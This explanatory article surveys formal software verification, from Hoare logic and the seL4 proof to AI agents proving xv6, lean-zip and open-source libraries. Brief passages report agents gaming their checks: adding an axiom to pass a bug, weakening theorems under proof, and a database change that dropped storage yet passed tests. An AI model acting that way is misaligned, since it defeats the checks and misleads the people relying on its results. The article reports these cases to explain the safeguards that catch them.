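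Most of the counterexamples CBMC found on VibeOS were not bugs. It produced 3,670 across 600 functions, which the system merged into 785 groups. The system then restored the real code of the called functions, tested whether callers could supply the inputs, and tried to trigger each fault in a compiled program. A language model also judged whether the situation could arise in the real system. These checks left 43 reports. Sun and colleagues read the source code and confirmed 21 of them, in 13 functions.

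BMC-Agent was compared with FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver. Of FM-Agent's 120 reports, 20 were real bugs. Only four faulty functions were found by both systems. FM-Agent found six cases where a function broke its documented contract or did things in the wrong order, such as a sound driver that reported success after failing halfway through. BMC-Agent found none of these six. It mostly found memory and arithmetic errors, for which CBMC has built-in checks.

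The solver confirms each counterexample, but the model's decisions determine how many bugs the system finds. Sun and colleagues tested this on 47 functions that contained 11 of the confirmed bugs. The system found only two of the 11 when fixed settings replaced the model's choice of checks and limits. It found one when it ran without the model's judgement of which situations were realistic. The system also uses that judgement to identify which contracts to repair.

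Checking each function took about 85 seconds and cost about 15 cents, although the cost is an estimate because the logs covered only 43% of the calls to the model. At that rate, checking a program with 10,000 functions would cost about $1,500. The models used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, were well behind the best models of late 2026.

BMC-Agent also found bugs in software that people have tested for years. Sun and colleagues proposed 42 fixes to Linux, and its maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Most of these concern how code handles failures that are rarely tested. For example, one driver switched off a clock after failing to suspend the device. In eleven other projects, the researchers confirmed 68 defects by reading the source. Of these, 51 were in projects that already undergo continuous fuzzing, in which a service runs them on many generated inputs. Seven were in a C compiler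 written mainly by Claude.

Many other functions, including decoders in the encryption library OpenSSL, were reported as "verified clean", which means CBMC found no violation of the selected checks, within the chosen number of loop passes, for inputs that satisfy the contract. A language model chose the optional checks and the limits and wrote the contract, so an auditor has to examine all three before relying on the result.

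## Proof with human-written invariants: the seL4 operating-system kernel

A bounded model checker such as CBMC cannot cover a loop that may run any number of times, because it has to copy out every pass. An invariant covers all the passes at once. Astrée finds some invariants by widening, but no algorithm can find an invariant for every correct loop and also prove that it is sufficient. A person can often do this for a particular loop, because whoever wrote it usually had a reason to expect it to work. Escher Technologies' *Verifying loops* argues that termination proofs are worthwhile despite the halting problem, because a verifier only has to deal with loops that somebody designed to stop.

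### Floyd–Hoare logic

In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed attaching logical statements to the points of a flowchart, and in 1969 Tony Hoare turned the idea into proof rules for program text. Hoare's rules use triples of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if the precondition P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x = x + 1 {x = 4} is a valid triple.

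The rule for assignments works backwards. To make sure that x ≤ 10 after `x = x + 1`, put x + 1 in place of x, which gives x + 1 ≤ 10. So x must be at most 9 beforehand. A tool can apply rules like this mechanically to any code without loops. A loop needs an invariant I. If B is the loop's condition and S is its body, the rule is:

- If {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B: S {I and not B}.

In other words, if one pass preserves I, any number of passes does, and B must be false when the loop ends.

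Here is a loop adapted from Escher's example, which fills a table with the value `k`:

```
i = 0
while i != size:
    table[i] = k          # table has places 0 to size - 1
    i = i + 1
```

The goal is that every place in the table holds `k` at the end. A suitable invariant is "0 ≤ i ≤ size, and every place before i holds k". It has to pass three checks:

1. It is true when the loop starts. At that point `i` is 0, and there are no places before 0.
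2. Each pass preserves it. If it is true and `i` differs from `size`, then `i` is less than `size`, so `table[i]` exists. After the write, places 0 to `i` hold `k`. Adding one to `i` makes the statement true again.
3. It gives the goal when the loop ends. At that point `i` equals `size`, so every place before `size` holds `k`.

The argument is the same for five places and for five billion.

The weaker statement "0 ≤ i ≤ size" is true on every visit to the loop head and passes the first two checks. It fails the third because, when the loop ends, it shows only that `i` equals `size` and nothing about the table's contents. It does prove that the loop never writes outside the table, so whether an invariant is useful depends on the goal.

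The other half, "every place before i holds k", is also always true and would give the goal, but it fails the second check. That check has to consider every state the statement allows, including i = −1. There are no places before −1, so the statement holds, and the loop then writes to `table[-1]`. The program never reaches that state, but the statement doesn't rule it out. A usable invariant must be strong enough that the loop preserves it, which is why people often have to add facts that seem unrelated to the goal.

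A Hoare triple guarantees a result only if the code finishes, so termination needs a separate proof. Here `size - i` is a ranking function because the invariant keeps it from going below zero and each pass through the loop lowers it by one.

### Annotations and whole proofs

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, let programmers write these statements next to the code. In a similar notation, the loop becomes:

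```
while i != size
    invariant 0 <= i <= size
    invariant every place before i holds k
    decreases size - i
{ ... }
```

The verifier turns the checks into formulas and sends them to an SMT solver, so the programmer writes no proof steps for a loop this simple. At a function call, the verifier uses the function's precondition and postcondition the way BMC-Agent uses a contract.

When a check fails, the code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have returned "unknown" for a true statement. In the last case, the programmer adds an intermediate fact that breaks the proof into smaller steps. Escher Technologies planned to have its verifier work out ranking functions and the simpler invariants for counting loops, but considered full invariants hard to infer in general.

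In the proof assistants Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, users write the whole proof, usually as a script of commands such as "use induction on i" or "apply this lemma". After each command the system shows what remains to be proved, and at the end it checks the whole proof. This takes much more work, but users can state and prove almost any mathematical claim about a program without depending on a solver to find the argument.

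### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that does as little as possible. It controls access to memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that it runs in autonomous aircraft and in mass-produced electric cars.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification of what each operation should do. The proof goes through an intermediate description, which the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The three levels treat the choice of the next thread (a running task) like this:

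| Level | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down |
| C code | Do the same search with pointers and arrays |

The C code refines the abstract specification, meaning it does only what the specification allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R between abstract and concrete states. Suppose R links an abstract state σ to a concrete state s, and the code can move from s to s′. The specification must then allow a move from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′. If this holds for every such step, and R links the initial states, then every run of the kernel, however long, matches a run the specification allows.

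The theorem holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious. Klein and colleagues also proved that every call to the kernel finishes, so the kernel cannot enter an endless loop as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The team needed more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as "only the idle thread is in the idle state". Others are needed to prove that a shortcut is safe. For example, the kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to the objects in it. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the code only checks whether one entry in a tree of access rights has any children. The team used a chain of invariants about that tree to prove that this check is enough.

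Many invariants also involve the whole kernel. If one function relies on a correctly linked list, the team has to prove that no other function can damage the list.

### The effort behind the proof

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 went into seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about six person-years.

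Proving the link between the abstract and executable specifications took eight of the 11 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into working out and proving invariants. Proving the link from the executable specification to the C code took less than three, because the team could reuse most of what it had already proved.

The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them related to bugs. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification then found 144 more. Many were typing mistakes or missing checks, but some could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

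Changing verified code takes more work when the change disturbs more invariants. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change, which made replies to messages more efficient, affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long needs about four times the work.

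### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program behaves as the C proof requires. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. Researchers also proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. By March 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser, but they still covered only a single processor core and did not rule out leaks through timing.

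In July 2026 one of the remaining assumptions, that cache operations work correctly, turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with certain access rights could make the kernel clean the cache for memory that was no longer mapped, which crashed the whole system. Every earlier version had the bug, including verified configurations. The theorem was still correct, because it applied only if cache operations worked.

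For its next release, 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation audited code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations, and fixed unverified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. An explicit list of the proofs' assumptions shows reviewers where to look for such issues.

In 2026, the company Proofcraft proved that seL4 enforces confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, after earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity there. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn information from the kernel or other programs without authorisation. Barry (2026), who worked on the proof, explains that AArch64 added a difficulty because the state of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that this leftover data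 does not leak.

### Outside evidence from CompCert

Software with a valid proof can still fail in practice if the proof's model of the world is wrong, so tests by people outside the project are valuable. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that its main stages preserve a program's behaviour. In 2011, Yang and colleagues, from outside the project, tested CompCert and other compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith, looking for compiled programs that gave wrong results.

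Tests with Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, but none in its verified stages. According to the testers' account, quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange and optimise code, but CompCert had none there. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version.

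The comparison shows that the proof had a practical effect, since the same method found faults in ordinary compilers and in CompCert's unverified parts.

### The xv6 proof of 2026

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its kernel with the help of AI agents. They posted the work in September 2026 and extended it in October, and the figures here come from the October version.

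The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof covers those instructions and uses a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or an error from a permitted list, such as a failure to start the program because memory has run out. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and with interrupts and power cuts at any moment.

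The theorem also covers several other commands, including ones that save files and read them back after a restart. If the user overwrites the shell (the program that reads commands), the theorem no longer limits the output, but it still guarantees that the kernel preserves its invariants.

With eight cores, the number of possible orders of events is enormous. The proof avoids examining them one by one by using concurrent separation logic, an extension of Hoare's rules that keeps track of which piece of code owns which data. Consider:

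```
acquire(lock)
count = count + 1
release(lock)
```

The addition may take three instructions, so another core could change `count` halfway through. In the proof, the lock owns `count` while the lock is free. `acquire` passes ownership to the caller, and `release` requires the caller to give it back. Code may read or write `count` only while it has ownership, so these three lines can be proved without considering any other core.

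These rules also exposed bugs. One kernel function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock, and the proof failed because the function did not own that data. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a user program. It also found an error in the standard RISC-V model that let one core restore a memory mapping another had just removed.

### What the AI agents did

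The project took 102 days. Claude Code agents wrote almost 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines in the Rocq development, and other tools generated the rest. The two researchers sent 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, and also paid to rent computers. They did not need to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

The researchers had to supply much of the design. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification and invariants, but poor at choosing abstractions and deciding which code should own which shared data. For the file system, the agents first reasoned about individual bytes on the disk, and their specifications became too long and fragile to finish. The agents succeeded after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories.

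Two incidents show why somebody has to inspect more than whether Rocq accepts a proof. In one, an agent was asked to verify a function that contained a bug and did not notice it. The agent changed the kernel's code and added a new axiom to get past the bug. An axiom is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, so the project now prints every axiom that the main theorem depends on.

In the other case, an early theorem about recovery after a power cut was worthless because it assumed that each restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in its notes, but the researchers had not read that far and found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished. Rocq could not have detected the problem, because the theorem was true as written.

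To understand the final theorem, a reader needs 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, about as many as in seL4's abstract specification, and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare their computer model with an emulator and two RISC-V processor designs, and found 35 differences. One of the more serious was that their model disk always completed requests in order, while the emulated disk did not, so they had to change the model and the affected proofs. They also had to replace their first model of shared memory, which did not allow a core to read a value that another core had already overwritten.

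### How the two kernels compare

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | 200,000 lines in 2009 | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years, including tools | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Start-up and assembly code | Assumed correct in 2009 | Proved |
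| Every kernel call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved later | Not proved |

Even if both researchers worked on xv6 every day, they would have spent about seven person-months on it, roughly a thirtieth of the time the seL4 proof took. AI does not account for the whole difference, because the xv6 project could build on a mature logic library and an existing processor model, while the seL4 team had to develop much of its own technology. On the other hand, seL4 was designed to be easy to verify, unlike xv6.

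The theorems also cover different properties. The xv6 theorem establishes a safety property, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it produces output. They have not proved that every process keeps making progress, or that one process cannot read another's secrets. By contrast, seL4 has proofs that kernel calls finish and that the kernel can keep programs' information separate.

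AI agents also made it practical to keep the xv6 proof up to date. The proof concerns exact machine instructions, so even a small change to the C code can move addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. Of the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Most of these repairs were mechanical. Strengthening a specification or an invariant was much slower, because the agents had to revise every proof that relied on it, and the researchers often discovered the next missing fact only after the agents tried again.

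## AI agents writing code and proof together: the lean-zip compression library

In the xv6 project, AI agents proved facts about a kernel that people had already written. An agent that also writes the program can choose code that is easy to reason about, and can rewrite it when a proof gets stuck. lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, came out of such an experiment in early 2026. It reproduces zlib, a very widely used C compression library. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described it in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

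### How the work was divided

Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving, did the work in four steps:

1. It wrote a plain, readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved key properties of this version as theorems.
4. It began a faster version, with proofs that it behaves exactly like the readable one. This step was still under way when de Moura wrote.

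People supplied the goal, the public description of the format, the tests and Lean. Morrison gave Claude little guidance and built no special tools for it. De Moura doesn't say how long the work took or what it cost, and accounts differ on whether one agent or ten did it.

### What the main theorem covers

DEFLATE compresses data in two stages. It first replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so that `abcabcabc` becomes `abc` followed by "go back 3 places and copy 6 characters". It then applies Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short bit patterns and rare symbols longer ones. The decompressor undoes the two stages in reverse order.

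A proof can treat the stages separately. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two encoders, and D₁ and D₂ their decoders. If D₁(E₁(x)) = x for every x, and D₂(E₂(y)) = y for every y, then D₁(D₂(E₂(E₁(x)))) = D₁(E₁(x)) = x.

The main theorem covers the whole zlib format. For any data smaller than one gigabyte (2^30 bytes) and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Claude also proved similar theorems for gzip and raw DEFLATE.

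The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Claude used a step counter, like the one that makes Lean accept a recursive function without a ranking function, and picked a data size for which it could show that the counter never runs out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, though they may still work.

The theorem leaves out a lot, as this pair of functions shows:

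```
compress(data, level): return data
decompress(data): return data
```

These functions satisfy the same theorem for input of any size, but they don't make the data any smaller. So the theorem doesn't guarantee a good compression ratio, or limit the time and memory the library uses. It also doesn't show by itself that other programs can read lean-zip's output, so the tests in step 2 still matter.

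The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed. It places no limit on what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file. lean-zip can also read ZIP archives, which have headers containing the name and size of each file inside, but no theorems cover the code that reads them.

### The fuzzing test of April 2026

Kiran Gopinathan set an AI agent to attack the library and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Gopinathan also removed the optional links to the original C library, so that only lean-zip's own Lean code remained.

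The Claude agent started 16 fuzzers covering six parts of the library: the compressor and the readers for ZIP, gzip, raw DEFLATE, tar and tar.gz files. The agent also built versions of the program that report memory faults and undefined operations as they happen, ran two static analysers, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found four inputs that crashed it, but no memory faults in the verified code.

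Gopinathan traced the failures to two bugs. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To read n bytes from a file, the runtime did roughly this:

```
space = 24 + n              # 64-bit arithmetic
buffer = reserve(space)
read up to n bytes into buffer
```

The extra 24 bytes hold information about the array. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but may write far more, overflowing the buffer. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by stating that its contents take up 2^64 − 1 bytes. When Gopinathan published, every version of Lean 4 had the bug and a fix was awaiting approval.

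The theorem is still true, because it is about the Lean functions as mathematical objects, whose arrays can have any length. The runtime has to reproduce that behaviour on a real machine, so it belongs to the trusted base. Proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the mistake in the C++ code. The bug is also unrelated to Lean's proof checker, in which a separate bug was found in July 2026.

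The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which tries to allocate as much memory as the header specifies without comparing that size to the size of the archive. A 156-byte file whose header lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first and rejects the file.

The proof did not cover the archive reader. Someone could have specified that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains, and the reader as written would have failed that specification. Both bugs begin with the same unchecked number, so checking it in the archive reader would also have kept the malicious ZIP file from triggering the runtime bug, though other Lean programs would still have been exposed to that bug.

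The absence of memory faults in the verified code is good evidence, but mostly about Lean as a language. Lean normally requires either a proof that an array index is in range or a runtime check, so Lean code without a round-trip theorem would also avoid most of these faults. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, called the library "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and credited Lean's type system. Its tools mainly detect crashes and memory faults, so they might miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without reporting an error. The round-trip theorem rules out that failure for the inputs it covers.

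### Using the proof to make the code faster

Programmers are often reluctant to optimise code that works, since clever changes can introduce rare errors. A proof makes this safer. For example, a simple Huffman decoder reads one bit at a time and follows a branching diagram until it reaches a symbol. A faster one looks up several bits at once in a table. If an agent proves that

fast(x) = simple(x) for every input x,

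then every theorem about the simple decoder's results also holds for the fast one. The agent can try an unusual layout for the table, and if the table is wrong for even one bit pattern, the proof will fail.

Agents have since made many such changes to optimise lean-zip, and Lean rechecked the proof after each one. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other highly optimised libraries were faster than lean-zip, and lean-zip used more memory.

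Speed must be measured separately because the theorem doesn't cover it. The benchmark must also record output size, since the fastest way to satisfy the round-trip theorem is to leave the file uncompressed. An agent could rule this out by proving that the new compressor's output is identical to the old one's, but that would also forbid improvements in compression. Lorica describes a coding agent that similarly made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A theorem stating that saved data can always be read back would have blocked that change, provided the agent could not edit the theorem.

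### What a small proof costs

A smaller project that lean-zip inspired gives an idea of the cost. The author of ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) wrote a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder moves between numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and gives a starting number and a number of bits to read, and adding those bits to the starting number gives the next state. In an example with 16 states, five of them stand for the symbol B:

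| State for B | Bits to read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12–15 |

The last column covers every state exactly once, so for any next state, exactly one of the B states leads to it. The format's specification supplies three sample tables for testing. The theorem states that this property holds for every symbol in every table the function can build.

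Several language models could prove this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20-a-month subscription. But they had to change the code that builds the table, because its step-by-step style made the proofs harder. The finished decoder was also ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program.

### The CLEVER benchmark

Single projects can't show how often agents succeed. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 161 short programming problems. For each one, a system reads an English description, writes a formal specification in Lean, and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems within the ten-minute limit.

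Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three coding agents that could search Lean's libraries and see its error messages:

| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, by CLEVER's own scoring (161 problems) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against a sound reference (78 problems) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
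| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification (157 problems) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| Median time for a proof attempt | 6.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 47 minutes |

The low scores in the first row are mostly due to flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. Fifteen of these specifications used "and" where "if" was needed. For example, a reference might say "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item" when the intended meaning is "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item". No program can satisfy the first version for an empty list. In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the English description was ambiguous, and the agents' specifications never matched the reference.

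The third row, however, may slightly overstate the agents' success. It counts a problem as a success if either of two runs succeeded. The agents also judged whether their own specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. Agents proved programs correct against some faulty references without difficulty. Claude did this for 34 of the 81 problems in which the reference or a function it relied on was flawed.

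One problem was infeasible because proving that the program always works would essentially prove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. The program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. The difficulty recalls the halting problem because the proof must show that this process always stops.

Claude's proof attempts cost a median of $1.17, but a few very slow ones raised the mean to $2.26. Attempts that hit the one-hour limit cost about $11 each. Of 805 attempts at the proof tasks, Claude failed or ran out of time on 27, GPT-5.4 on 59 and Kimi on 170. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. As a result, some failed attempts counted as successes until the researchers added a check for such edits.

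CLEVER is therefore nearly solved, apart from errors in the benchmark itself. Its problems are single functions, and Sosso and colleagues recommend moving on to programs with many functions. VERINA, a similar benchmark, was slightly further from solved in an earlier trial, where the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, proved 159 of the 183 correct entries.

### Thousands of proofs in Rocq

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) set a harder task in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They deleted the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, the Rocq library for concurrent separation logic on which the xv6 proof also builds. They kept the lemma statements and had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 prove each one again. If Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the error and the remaining goal, and could try up to 30 times.

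The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. The work took about 380 hours of model time, an average of five minutes per lemma, though the slowest took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues used a subscription and give no total price. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas they tried about Rust's standard library, and all 318 in reglang, a library about regular languages. An earlier AI prover had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

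The original proofs are public, so Claude may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked the agent's internet access and report that its proofs, except for trivial ones, differed from the originals. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in the Lean version of Iris. The agent proved them all in under two hours, although similar proofs existed in Rocq.

These sets are completely solved, but the task left out much of what makes verification hard. Experts had already chosen the definitions and split the theory into lemmas of a manageable size, which the xv6 agents did badly. The size of the steps matters, because on the same material the agent proved 90.3% of the 72 Lean lemmas on the first attempt, but only 75.5% of the 49 larger lemmas in the Rocq version.

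The agent could also have cheated by deleting the target lemma or replacing it with a weaker one, because the file would still pass Rocq's check. Kan and colleagues therefore checked separately that each lemma was still present and unchanged, and banned new axioms. They also stopped any proof command that ran for more than 300 seconds, since some commands search forever.

Kimi K2.6, a weaker model than Opus 4.7, proved all 40 lemmas in a file of short proofs but took about seven times as long. It often failed after 30 retries on proofs of more than about fifty lines, whereas Opus 4.7 completed some of more than two hundred lines.

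### A whole program in half an hour

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent less to start from. They supplied passages from the RISC-V processor manual and asked for an interpreter, a program that carries out a processor's instructions in software. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, had to write the specifications, code and proofs without human help.

For an instruction that jumps to a calculated address, the agent proved that:

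- the saved return address is the current address plus 4;
- the new address is the calculated one with its last bit set to zero;
- memory and all other registers stay the same.

Without the last property, an instruction could jump correctly and damage unrelated data on the way.

The agent finished all 47 instructions within 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs, and a tool translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests that a model had written, and 98.2 million fuzzing runs produced no crash or hang.

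The proofs don't cover the translation to C++ or the 88 lines that handle input and output. Nobody reviewed the specifications, so if the agent misread the manual, the same misreading could appear in the specification, the code and the tests. Fuzzing for crashes would not reveal an instruction that calculates the wrong number.

Fang and Xiong also ran the task with Dafny. The agent wrote 2,070 lines but did not finish verifying them in 30 minutes. When Dafny's SMT solver timed out, it gave no useful reason, so the agent kept guessing at new conditions, whereas Rocq showed the agent exactly what remained to be proved. They ran each tool only once, so this is weak evidence that proof assistants suit agents better in general.

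### Moving large proofs to Lean

Agents have also handled much larger developments when they had an existing proof to follow. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one researcher, directing several agents at once, moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The first verified version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The main difficulty in the move was that the agents' tasks depended on one another, so a poorly chosen shared definition could cause problems in many proofs.

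After Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished the xv6 proof in Rocq, they had an agent translate it into Lean. The Lean version was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times as fast.

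## AI-written proofs for existing code: 123 open-source libraries

The agent that wrote lean-zip could choose code that was easy to prove. Most of the software people already depend on is in C or C++, and its programmers seldom planned for a proof or wrote a formal specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 libraries of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. Its authors include Dino Distefano, one of the inventors of Infer, and Nickolai Zeldovich, who worked on the xv6 proof.

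Every library needed a specification, which the project took from existing tests. All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A project that joins OSS-Fuzz supplies a harness, a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. For a compression library it might look like this:

```
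test(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    assert decompress(packed) == data
```

A fuzzer runs this function on millions of values of `data` and reports any that make it crash. Replacing "none of the inputs we tried caused a crash" with "no input causes a crash" turns the test into a theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called OSS-Verify, which proves that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program stops normally, with no memory error or failed assertion. That guarantee has to hold however the modelled operating system responds to the program's requests, and wherever it places the program's memory.

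Because the theorem requires the program to stop, proving it includes proving termination for all those inputs. The harness above also contains an assertion, so its theorem would include the round-trip property that Claude proved for lean-zip. A harness without assertions gives a weaker theorem that only rules out crashes and endless loops.

The 64-megabyte limit makes the number of inputs finite, but that number has more than 150 million digits, so the proof has to use invariants to cover the inputs together. Raising the limit requires generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

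Many memory errors don't cause a crash. If a program reads the ninth byte of an eight-byte buffer, it usually gets whatever is stored next to the buffer and carries on. The project therefore builds C and C++ code with two tools that OSS-Fuzz also uses, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. They add checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or performs an operation whose result the language doesn't define. A proof that the program never crashes then shows that none of these checks ever fails.

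### Why the proofs are about machine code

The theorem is about a program compiled for RISC-V, the processor design that the xv6 proof also used. The compiled file contains the library, the harness and the standard routines they call. Its instructions, together with models of the processor and of Linux, determine everything the program can do.

A proof about the C source would have to deal with undefined behaviour, meaning operations such as writing past the end of an array, which a compiler may assume never happen. An example in Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* shows what can go wrong. In simplified form:

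```
# first and second are neighbouring arrays with 8 places each
second[0] = 123
for i from 0 to 8:
    first[i] = 0
return second[0]
```

The last pass writes to `first[8]`, which has the same memory address as `second[0]`, so a programmer who knows the layout would expect the result 0. The GCC compiler assumed that a write to `first` could not change `second`, so the program returned 123 although the memory held 0. GCC gave no warning.

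At the level of machine code, each instruction has a definite effect and, as in the xv6 proof, nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the same processor model also works for every language that compiles to that processor. But the trusted base now includes the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles still considers very large. Tests in the xv6 project showed that such models can be wrong.

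The models cover only single-threaded programs that are statically linked, meaning all their code is in one file and they load no shared libraries when they start. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, lists threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified programs use musl, a simpler alternative, so the proofs don't apply directly to the files on most people's computers. A mistake in a library's own logic would usually affect both versions, so the proofs are still useful evidence about the x86 version. But anyone who relies on them for that version has to trust a compiler again, along with glibc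 and any x86-specific code.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why x86 is harder. The musl function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, including four branches. The glibc version used on the processor in Zellic's tests has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Programs that use glibc also execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching their own first line.

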